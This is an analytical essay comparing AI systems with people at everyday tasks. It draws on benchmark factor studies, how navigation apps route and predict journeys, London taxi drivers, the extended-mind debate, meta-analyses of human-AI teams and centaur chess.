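Some of this agreement comes from general progress. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on different tasks would rise together even if the tasks had little to do with each other. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment with a slightly different measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no true fall. A large common factor remained in both cases.

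Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a common factor, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

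Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller factor. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This pattern matched Anthropic's apparent priorities, which suggests that models become good at what their developers work on. In the deep world, a system that keeps getting better at physics should also get better at planning a week's meals, but in the contingent world its meal planning may not improve until somebody trains it for that.

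Studies also disagree about how well test scores carry over to practical work. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) examined ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence. It compared models' scores on the puzzles with their results in question answering, information extraction and coding, and with people's votes for the answers they preferred. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better on the other measures.

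Zhu's results are more favourable to a common factor. For each of four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, Zhu predicted each model's score from its average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, so the benchmarks measure slightly more than a single ability. The two studies are compatible, because an average of eleven varied tests can be a good predictor even if one set of puzzles is a poor one. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks, and none of the twelve benchmarks requires a system to pick up an object.

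### From a common factor to one bedroom

Even if a single factor explained all the variance in models' scores, the best model could still be worse than people at a given task. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 on a mathematics test, and 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 on a test of tidying a child's bedroom. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variance. A teenager who scores 50 in mathematics and 95 in tidying is worse than the best model at mathematics but far better at tidying. The factor does not show this because it only describes how the models differ from one another.

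*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real models. The scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks shared a general factor, but this did not prevent some models from failing a particular task. When ten models from 2025 played a memory game with tokens hidden in boxes, shown as pictures, some scored close to zero, while eleven human volunteers mostly did very well. The best model got a perfect score on the easy version, and newer models may do better.

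Given a strong common factor, the system with the higher general score is probably better at tidying, if tidying belongs to the same family of abilities as the tested tasks. But this prediction is far from exact. In Zhu's data, estimates based on the average were off by nearly half a standard deviation (a standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores were spread).

It is harder to predict when a system will overtake people, because there is no reason to assume that scores on different tasks will keep rising in a fixed ratio. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a very large gain in ability, or the opposite. In the bedroom example, each extra point in tidying goes with 20 more in mathematics. If that ratio held, the models would need to score 1,900 in mathematics, where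 the maximum is 100, to match the teenager at tidying. But the ratio might not hold, and the next model might score 4 in tidying, or 90.

If performance on different tasks depends largely on one common factor, a system that is far above people on nearly all tested tasks will probably also beat them at a new task of a similar kind. Someone who expects a person to be better at planning meals would then need a reason specific to meals, such as the person knowing about a relative's dislike of coriander that the system hasn't been told about. Tidying a bedroom has less in common with the tested tasks because it also takes hands, so finding out who is better at it would require giving the system and a person the same messy room.

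## What a navigation app does better than its user, and what it leaves to the user

Navigation apps are the usual example in the argument from tools, and few people would trust their own sense of direction over a phone's directions in an unfamiliar city. But getting from home to work involves several tasks, and the app does only some of them.

A navigation app first works out where the phone is. Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. The signal travels at the speed of light, so the delay before it arrives gives the distance to the satellite. If the phone had a perfect clock, the distances to three satellites would be enough to fix its position. A phone's clock is not that good, and an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres, so the phone uses a fourth satellite to correct the clock.

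The resulting position may still be several metres off, which in a city can show the car inside a building. The app therefore matches it to a stored map. *DuETA* (2022), a paper on arrival times in the Chinese service Baidu Maps, defines this kind of map as a directed graph, which is a set of road segments and a record of which segments lead into which. The app compares the phone's recent positions with the nearby segments and picks the one the car is most likely to be on. A car that was on the motorway ten seconds ago is probably still there, even if its latest position is closer to the road alongside.

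### Finding the quickest route

Suppose a woman can drive from Home to Work by three routes, through junction A, junction B or both. The drive takes 4 minutes from Home to A, 2 from Home to B, 1 from B to A, 5 from A to Work and 8 from B to Work.

| Route | Normal traffic | Congestion between B and A |
|---|---|---|
| Home, A, Work | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Home, B, Work | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
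| Home, B, A, Work | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 |

In normal traffic, the fastest route goes from Home through B and A to Work and takes 8 minutes. If congestion raises the time from B to A to 4 minutes, that route takes 11 minutes, and the fastest one goes from Home through A to Work in 9. A driver who sticks to her usual route loses two minutes.

Anyone can add up the times for three routes, but a city has far too many routes for that. With two choices at each of 30 junctions, there would be more than a billion. Route planners are designed to avoid checking them all, although a University of York press release, *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025), describes a satnav as calculating "every possible route". The classic method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, always extends the shortest unfinished journey. From Home,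 the program can reach B in 2 minutes and A in 4. It continues from B, because B is closer, and finds that going through B gets to A in 3 minutes instead of 4. Continuing from A, it reaches Work in a total of 8 minutes, compared with 10 if it took the direct road from B. No unfinished journey is shorter than 8 minutes, so the program can stop. This route is guaranteed to be the fastest if the times are accurate.

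This is still slow on a map of a whole country, so programs prepare shortcuts in advance. *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024) describes a common way to do this and lists Google Maps among the systems that use it. The program removes the least important junctions one by one, adding shortcuts so that the shortest times stay the same. Removing A from the small network leaves a 6-minute shortcut from B to Work, and the best journey from Home still takes 8 minutes. When traffic changes, the shortcuts have to change too. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) surveys a version that chooses the shortcuts from the road layout alone, so a computer can quickly fill in new times.

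### Predicting the arrival time

Current speeds are not enough to predict an arrival time. A car that leaves at 7:40 may reach the ring road at 8:10, after rush hour has begun. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Google used to predict travel times under changing traffic. The model divides roads into stretches of about twenty segments, each 50 to 100 metres long. For each stretch, it uses speeds from the previous 34 minutes and average speeds at that time of day and week over the past 17 weeks. It then predicts how long a car will take to drive the stretch if it enters now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes.

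The app adds these predictions up in order. If the first few stretches should take 12 minutes, it uses the predictions for 10 and 20 minutes ahead to estimate how long the next stretch will take 12 minutes from now.

In September 2020 Google reported that its estimates had been accurate for over 97% of trips even before it adopted this kind of model. According to DeepMind (2020), which helped build it, the model eliminated more than half of the remaining inaccurate estimates in some cities, such as Taichung. So if 3% of a city's trips had bad estimates before, fewer than 1.5% would have them afterwards. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues count an estimate as bad when its error exceeds "some threshold", so the percentages do not show how many minutes off a typical estimate is. They also compare the app with its earlier versions, not with people. Someone who has driven the same commute for ten years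 may predict her arrival fairly well most days, but she could not do the same in a town she has never visited.

### Where the advantage comes from

The app has three main advantages over an ordinary driver: fresh data, exact search and freedom from fatigue.

In the example, the driver lost two minutes because she did not know one number, the new time from B to A. If a friend had phoned to tell her, she could have done the sum herself. The app has the number because the phones of other drivers on that road report how fast they are moving. Without that data, the app would search the network just as exactly but with the old times, so it would send her by her usual route and she would still lose the two minutes.

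*Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (2026) illustrates how much estimated driving times can vary with the data and model used. Times from a simple calculation were 21% below Google's on average, or about three minutes per trip. A better model reduced the average difference to 1%. Dijkstra's method would run equally well on either set of times, but it might choose different routes.

The app's exact search matters more as the road network grows, because nobody can compare all the sensible routes across London in their head. The app also doesn't get tired, which matters most at the end of a long day, when a driver may miss a turning or forget about the roadworks she passed that morning.

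None of these advantages is general intelligence. The search would work just as well if the numbers were prices or lengths of pipe, but a person would have to set up the new problem. The app also cannot work out that the driver should stay at home because her son has a fever.

### Racing a taxi driver

London's licensed taxi drivers are much harder to beat than the average motorist. They typically spend three or four years learning the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. In *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (2025), Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues asked 43 of these drivers to call out routes from memory. On average, the drivers thought for about 14 seconds before naming the first street and then paused for 1.8 seconds between streets. They named streets on district boundaries more quickly, which suggests that they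 had planned the route across districts before filling in the details. In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (2025), Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec also found that drivers make some decisions early, and that the complexity of the route predicts which ones.

This planning is impressive, but neither result shows that a driver's route is quicker than an app's. Griesbauer and colleagues told the drivers to ignore congestion, the condition in which live data helps an app most.

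*Developing and Deploying a Taxi Price Comparison Mobile App in the Wild* (Noulas, Salnikov and colleagues, 2017) compares the journey times of black cabs and Ubers in London. Over three days in February 2016, two researchers made 29 pairs of journeys across the city, leaving the same place for the same destination at about the same time, one in a black cab and the other in an Uber. None of the cab drivers used a navigation system, while Uber drivers typically followed one. The cabs were faster on 18 journeys, slower on 7 and level on 4, and averaged 14.06 minutes against 16.34 for the Ubers.

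If neither side had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur only about 4% of the time. So the cabs probably had an advantage, but it may have come from being allowed to use London's bus lanes rather than from their drivers' knowledge. However, the cabs did best in the dense centre, and their drivers tended to take side streets, whereas navigation systems favour main roads, which suggests skill. A repeat might turn out differently, because the experiment took place more than four years before Google announced its improved arrival-time predictions.

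Less formal races have gone both ways. In one that Evans staged for the magazine Autocar, described in *Uber vs London cab vs Sat Nav*, a car with a Garmin satnav won, a black cab finished four minutes later and an Uber came last. Evans thought the satnav would have done worse at rush hour, when a taxi gains more from bus lanes. An older BBC test fits that guess. According to Gizmodo's *London Cab Driver Takes on Sat-Nav—and Beats It By 27 Minutes*, the satnav won the first round, but the cab driver won by 27 minutes in rush-hour traffic.

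An app probably finds routes better than most people almost everywhere, but the evidence does not show that it beats the best human experts on their own streets. The experts' skill is also narrow. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* cites earlier research in which London taxi drivers did worse than other people on several memory tests, such as recalling a complicated drawing.

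### What the user still supplies

The user has to enter the destination, and the app will find an excellent route to it even if it is the wrong one. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* describes a couple on their way to Denmark who mistyped one letter and ended up in Puttgarten, on the island of Rügen, instead of Puttgarden, on the island of Fehmarn.

The user also knows the purpose of the trip. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (2026) compared Google Maps estimates with ambulances' actual travel times. The most urgent trips took only about 54% of the estimated time, and the two less urgent classes about 70% and 87%. Google's estimates may have been good for ordinary cars, but the app had no information about whether the vehicle was an ambulance or how urgent the call was. A system designed for ambulances reduced the average error on the most urgent trips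 by 79%.

Users also have many preferences that they never enter into the app. A father might take the 10-minute route from Home to Work because the road is smooth and the baby stays asleep. By the app's measure, he wastes two minutes every morning. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) cites GPS records in which commuters did not always take the shortest route, but notes that such records do not show which route the drivers meant to take. A driver who took a longer route may have done so by mistake or for a reason like the father's.

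Finally, the user can see the road. The app relies on its map, and if the map is wrong, the user may be the only one who can notice in time.

### Following the app into danger

*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) analysed news reports of 158 serious incidents in which a navigation device or app played a part. Fifty-two people died in them. Newspapers prefer dramatic accidents, and nobody counted the trips that ended safely, so these numbers do not show how risky it is to follow an app. The reports are more useful as evidence of what goes wrong.

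Where Lin and colleagues could identify a technical cause, about 53% of the incidents involved missing or incorrect facts about a road. The most common problems were the road's physical condition, such as its width or surface (30 incidents), and the clearance under a bridge (17). Missing or misplaced roads and other map features accounted for only 5 incidents, and temporary blockages for 3. The map usually showed the road in the right place but lacked the fact that made it dangerous. A program looking for the quickest route can choose a dirt track because its travel time is short. In November 2023, Google Maps suggested such a track through the Mojave Desert to drivers coming home from Las Vegas (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff warned people about the app again in summer 2026.

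Outdated maps cause a similar problem. If a bridge collapses overnight, it stays in the stored network, with its old travel time, until somebody reports the collapse and the map's operator removes it. An app can also show an open road as closed. In September 2026 Google Maps did this with the A9, a main road in Scotland, and directed drivers down a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that traffic blocked three Perthshire villages and that some residents could not leave home. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (DeCourville, 2026) attributes the disruption to a software glitch and describes days of traffic problems. Such an error can affect far more traffic than one driver's mistake, because the app can send everybody down the same road at once.

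Even correct information can have this effect. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes how navigation systems divert Easter traffic from the congested A13 motorway into the villages around San Bernardino, until the locals cannot get through.

Drivers could prevent some accidents by trusting their eyes. In one incident that Lin and colleagues studied, a driver was out at night when his device told him to turn right where a railway line ran beside a motorway slip road. He turned onto the tracks and jumped out before a train destroyed his car. Another driver followed her GPS onto train tracks and shut down the whole line, according to Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026).

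It is harder to check the app's advice in an unfamiliar place. Of the incidents where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved people from outside the area. This must be partly because people use navigation more when they are away from home, but local drivers also know which shortcuts flood and which lanes end at a farm gate. One woman who drove into a swamp said she did not know the area, so she had assumed the road was fine.

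## What our reliance on tools shows

The argument from tools generalizes from machines that already beat us at particular tasks. Some people take our reliance on tools as evidence of deference, the habit of handing decisions to an algorithm once it does better than we do. Others draw the opposite lesson, that general intelligence does not bring every particular skill with it, since people are general thinkers and still need maps.

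### From many tools to one system

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of a generally intelligent machine is confused. He would define intelligence as something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition, whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal. A good strategy for winning a basketball game, for example, is a bad one for losing on purpose. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and Pinker expects engineers to build better and better gadgets instead of one superintelligence. He doubts anyone would care whether the best automated driver was also a good babysitter.

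The argument from tools concludes that a single system would do better than humans at everything, but this doesn't follow from the success of many machines that each do one task. Pinker lists a babysitter, a translator and a machine that empties the dishwasher among the things engineers might want to build as well as possible. A family could own fifty such machines, each better than any person at one chore, and have no chore left at which a person was best. The family may not need a general system, since parents looking for a babysitter may not mind whether the machine can also drive.

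The inductive argument has become stronger since Pinker raised this objection, in the days of GPT-3, an early large language model. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and plan a week's meals, and models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. People can therefore extrapolate from one system that keeps improving at many tasks, which is a much better basis than separate tools that each do one job, such as a calculator and a satnav. Pinker admitted that some of his intuitions about what language models could do had been wrong.

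The tools we rely on are still an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones that succeeded. Looking only at them would lead us to overestimate how often tools succeed. Most of them also succeeded at tasks with clear goals and plentiful data. A route planner, for example, minimises travel time, and every completed trip gives its developers another measurement of its prediction error.

Chess is an even purer case. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) describes how Google's program AlphaZero taught itself the game in four hours and then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, an earlier computer champion, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero could learn this quickly by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won, and its developers can easily run as many games as they like. By contrast, nobody can put the same four-year-old to bed a million times, and her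 parents might not agree on how well each bedtime went. If she is asleep by eight after twenty minutes of crying, one parent may consider the evening a success and the other a failure.

Developers have sometimes found a substitute when they lacked a clear goal. It is hard to say exactly what makes a good conversation, but they trained language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of existing text, and this gave the models most of the ability they needed to converse well. Developers may find a similar substitute for childcare, but they would need records to train on, and most of what happens at bedtime is not recorded.

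The success of past tools is good evidence about everyday tasks similar to the ones those tools do, such as comparing prices or finding the cheapest week's meals. It is much weaker evidence about babysitting. A machine might still be good at babysitting, but the record of calculators and route planners is not much help in finding out.

### Handing over decisions

The argument from deference starts with how people behave. In *Homo Deus*, a talk about his book of the same name, Harari (2017) imagines someone who reaches a junction on the way to the station. Her instinct is to turn right, but Google Maps recommends turning left because of a traffic jam. She gets stuck if she ignores the app and arrives on time if she follows it. After this happens at enough junctions, she stops consulting her instinct.

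Harari thinks the same thing could happen with larger decisions, such as what to study or whom to marry, though he does not predict that it will. The algorithm would not have to be perfect for authority to shift to it, only better than the average human. He considers that a fairly low bar, because people make terrible mistakes in the most important decisions of their lives.

This account of how people behave is believable, but it leaves much uncertain about how competent the algorithm is. An algorithm that does better than the average human may still do worse than many humans. Suppose a trip across town takes the average driver 30 minutes by instinct and 26 with an app, while an experienced cab driver takes 24 without it. If everybody follows the app, the average driver saves four minutes, but the cab driver takes two minutes longer.

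People also hand over tasks for reasons that have little to do with quality. Many own a dishwasher that cleans pans worse than they would. In his 2018 article, Harari points out that if the World Health Organization identified a new disease, someone could update every AI doctor in the world within a split second, which is impossible with human doctors. He thinks such advantages might make it sensible to replace all the humans in some jobs, even if some of them still did the work better. People would then defer completely to machines that were not better than every human.

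People can also judge an algorithm's choice of route from experience much more easily than its choice of a degree or a spouse. A driver finds out within minutes whether she is in a traffic jam, and she can repeat the experiment twice a day, though she rarely learns how long the other road would have taken. Someone who lets an algorithm choose her degree or her husband may wait ten years for the result, and she never meets the people she would have married otherwise. If people came to trust algorithms with marriage because they had trusted them with traffic, that would show that trust can spread from one task to another, but it would not be evidence that the algorithms were good at choosing spouses.

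Relying on a tool can also create part of the gap in ability that seems to justify relying on it. Harari says in a Nautilus interview, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, that people who have followed Google Maps for a couple of years no longer know their own city. Suppose the app saves a woman four minutes per trip when she first installs it. Five years later she gets lost without it, so it saves her fifteen minutes, even though the app hasn't improved. A neighbour who never installed it might still be only four minutes slower than the app.

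Finally, people sometimes follow an algorithm when they could easily do better themselves, as the drivers who turned onto railway tracks did. Some arguments about catastrophic risk start from people handing decisions over to an algorithm, and for those arguments it may matter little whether the algorithm makes those decisions well. When people have stopped doing an everyday task themselves, that is a reason to compare the algorithm's results with theirs, but it doesn't show whose are better.

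### Whose skill is it?

The opposing argument starts from our own need for tools. A visitor cannot find her way around a strange city unaided, so a superintelligence might also be brilliant in general and still get lost.

But people need tools for different reasons. The visitor needs a map because she doesn't know where the streets are, and no amount of intelligence would let her work it out from her hotel room. She needs a calculator because she can keep only a few digits in her head, which is a limit of human brains rather than of intelligence itself. So our need for maps is a good reason to think that a superintelligence would also need a map, or at least the information on it, but our use of calculators gives us little reason to think it would struggle with long division.

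The argument also assumes that a skill is not really ours if we need a tool to exercise it. When a visitor finds the museum with a map, it isn't obvious whether the credit belongs to her, the map or the two together.

In *The extended mind*, a much-discussed philosophy paper, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people finding their way to a museum. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does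 for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers's general rule is that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking if it happened in her head, we should also call it part of her thinking when it happens outside. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about one second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and experiments suggest that players often do this to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers think the button is then part of how the player works out the answer.

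They do not extend this to every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily find the information in it, and accepts what he reads without question. He also wrote the address there himself after consciously accepting it, although they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. Someone who opens a guidebook once does not meet these conditions.

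A navigation app is a mixed case. Its owner may carry it everywhere, check it on every trip and follow it automatically, but she never knew the route it gives her, so she cannot have accepted that route in the past. The app also works out routes instead of just storing them, which makes it more like a calculator than a notebook. Gertler, a philosopher critical of the paper, separates its claim about processing, illustrated by a calculator clipped to its user, from its claim about beliefs, which she finds more contentious. It is therefore probably easier to argue that the app is part of its owner's thinking than to make the case for Otto's notebook.

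Anyone who credits the user with the tool's information also has to attribute its errors to her. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has written down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they would say he falsely believes the museum is there. By the same reasoning, a driver whose app still shows a bridge that collapsed last night is herself wrong about the bridge, and doesn't count as a competent navigator with a faulty phone.

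Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the best-known objection to Clark and Chalmers's argument. Menary (2010) printed their reply alongside the original paper in *The Extended Mind*, a collection of essays on the debate. They argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but that doesn't make the pencil part of her thinking. They also hold that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning without anyone assigning it. On their view, Otto's notebook makes up for his bad memory but isn't part of his mind.

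Clark and Chalmers anticipated part of this. One could explain Otto's walk by saying that he believed the address was in his notebook, and that the notebook listed 53rd Street. But Otto uses the notebook for everything, so explaining anything he does would require the same extra step. They think this is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

The claim about everyday tasks does not depend on who is right, as long as people and machines are judged by the same rule. Otto arrives at the museum on either view. If a person with a map counts as able to find the museum, so does an AI system with a map. If tools don't count, neither a person who has never seen the city nor a system with no information about it can find the museum. It is easy to mix the two rules by accident. Someone who compares a tourist holding a phone with a language model that has no tools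 will conclude that machines are hopeless at directions, while someone who gives the model every map in the world and takes away the tourist's phone will conclude the opposite.

If the same rule about tools applies to humans and to a superintelligence, the argument from maps still shows that general intelligence does not include every skill in advance. But it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to stay lost longer than a tourist would. Whether the system could always get the tool it needed is a separate question.

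### Which people, with which tools?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, proposes comparing advanced AI with people who have the best available tools, including the best AI tools. For example, an AI system that made pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, when artists had image generators. Grace also contrasts a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with a modern American of average intelligence, who can get delicious drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from what other people have discovered and built, so a comparison that excludes those discoveries and tools leaves out most of what people can do.

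Grace still sees some advantages for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by itself, over a person with tools. A comparable tool may not exist. The agent can also take the final goal into account in every part of its work, while a tool that does one part of the job has no information about that goal. And using one's own ability is usually smoother than using a tool, so a person who can multiply in her head will do it more often than a person who has to get out a calculator. Grace guesses that mental multiplication helps that person buy cheaper groceries but not make much better decisions about large sums, because anyone will get out a calculator before buying a house.

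She therefore expects the gap between AI agents and people with tools to be small for large, important tasks and wider for brief, fast and unimportant ones. Most everyday tasks are of the second kind. Shoppers could use their phones to work out which of two packets of rice is cheaper per kilo, but often they don't bother. A father whose toddler is running towards the road has no time to consult anything. Tools may thus do more to keep people competitive in science than in the supermarket, even though science is harder.

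Genewein and colleagues also call the human standard a moving target, so they fix human technology at its 2010 level. Their standard and Grace's can lead to different verdicts on the same performance. Suppose a system plans a family's weekly shop for £80. A parent with 2010 tools manages it for £95, and one with a current AI assistant manages it for £80. The system beats people by the 2010 standard but only ties with them by Grace's.

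Each standard suits a different purpose. A fixed date is useful for measuring how much machines have improved, because otherwise every improvement in AI that reaches the public also raises the human performance that machines are compared with. Grace wanted to know how strongly people would be pushed to give power to AI systems, which depends partly on what people could achieve with the tools they have.

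If people may use any tool, including the system they are competing with, the system can outperform them only if their involvement makes the results worse.

### Adding a person to a better tool

Human involvement often makes the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

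People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The table adds a calculated column showing how often the person or the AI (or both) would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

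| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

For hotel reviews, the last figure comes from 1 − 0.45 × 0.27. Under that assumption, somebody who always knew whether to trust herself or the AI could have reached about 88%, so even the weaker partner could have improved the result. In practice, people who were poor at spotting fake reviews were apparently also poor at spotting when the AI was wrong, and the combination scored four points below the AI alone. The bird-watchers seem to have been much better at choosing which judgment to trust. Choosing a hotel is an ordinary activity, so this is at least one everyday task in which an AI alone did better than people using the same AI.

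*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people can spoil the work of a better system. They may accept a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, or reject a right one because they do not understand it. They may interfere where the system needs no help and fail to step in on an unfamiliar case. They also become less vigilant after a long run of accurate answers, as a driver may after a thousand good routes.

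Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used studies of generative AI, which produces text or images, to test whether people work better with systems that can explain themselves in conversation. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The shortfall shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments.

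AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of the systems must have been weaker than current ones. Adding a human partner probably wouldn't help newer systems either, because if people lower the results when the AI is better than they are, they can lower them further when it is better still.

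Medicine offers a practical test, since many hospitals want a human to check what a machine recommends. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI helped clinicians, junior ones more than senior ones, but that the teams rarely combined the strengths of both fully. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone, although they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, goes further and warns that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, bringing a physician back into it tends to make outcomes worse.

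These averages may understate what people could contribute with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. In studies where the AI gave explanations, the combinations did better than either partner alone if people also got this feedback, and worse if they did not. The reanalysis compares different studies, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. But the pattern fits Harari's example of the junction, where drivers get feedback every day.

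How people and AI share the work may matter even more. In over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. By contrast, a driver and a navigation app divide the work. Only three of the 106 experiments involved dividing a task in advance like this, which is too few to conclude much. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than the others, although Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the division was the cause.

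A parent who overrules a meal planner's choice of dishes on a hunch may well make the menu worse, but if she tells the planner that her mother-in-law doesn't eat coriander and lets it do the rest, she probably makes the menu better. Both cases count as "human plus AI", which is one reason the average result is a poor guide to how a particular household will do.

### Chess players and their engines

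Chess has the longest record of people working with programs that beat them. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For several years afterwards, according to Harari, teams of people and computers (which players call centaurs) still did better than computers alone.

Players in a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament could use any computer help they liked. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online summary of research, quotes Kasparov's conclusion from the results. He thought a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it was better than a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, better than a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working with it. As with the bird-watchers, the skill that mattered was knowing how to use the program.

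This advantage did not last. *AI in Chess* dates the end of the centaur period to about 2014, and by 2018 Harari was writing that computers had become so good that their human partners had lost their value. The summary puts the gap between the best engine, as players call a chess program, and the best human at 820 points on the Elo scale, chess's rating system. The scale converts a gap in ratings into an expected score per game, with 1 for a win and a half for a draw:

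1 / (1 + 10^(820/400)) ≈ 0.009

The best human could therefore expect to score less than one point in 100 games against the engine. The exact figure is uncertain because ratings for people and engines come mostly from separate pools of games, but nobody doubts that the engine is stronger. A human partner this much weaker will nearly always be wrong to overrule the engine's move.

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for what people still add. Players have days to think about each move, and they use engines openly. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which promotes a database of such games, says that the engine does not do all the work and that player and engine research the opening moves together. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player writes that a new twelfth move, prepared long before a game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence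 champion, came from human inspiration.

It is hard to tell how much such ideas are worth. Lobanov presumably had an engine too, so when one of these players beats another, the winner may have had a faster computer or more patience. The many draws at the top are not conclusive either, since strong players often draw even when one is better. A fair test would pit an expert with an engine against a novice who plays whatever the same engine recommends, with the same hardware and time. If the expert won more often, the expert would be adding something to the engine's play.

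Harari suggests that what happened to chess teams might later happen in policing, medicine and banking. For any task at which machines keep improving, it is plausible that people do best at first, then teams of people and machines do, and finally machines do better alone than with a human partner. In chess, the middle stage lasted about fifteen years.

A person working with an AI could keep an advantage over the AI alone for much longer at home than in chess. Both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules fix the goal, so a strong engine has all the information about the position that its human partner has. A grandmother who minds two boys with an AI assistant's help knows which of them tends to lie about brushing his teeth, and she decides whether it is worth an argument tonight.

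## Whether a general system can borrow or build the skill it lacks

A superintelligence might not need every skill in advance, because it could use a tool that has the skill, learn the skill, or build a new tool. Byrnes makes this argument in *Response to Blake Richards*. If an AI as general as a very competent human were asked to fold proteins and did not know how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold did not exist, it would read papers and textbooks and try to invent it. If it could not write good advertising copy, it could train another AI that could.

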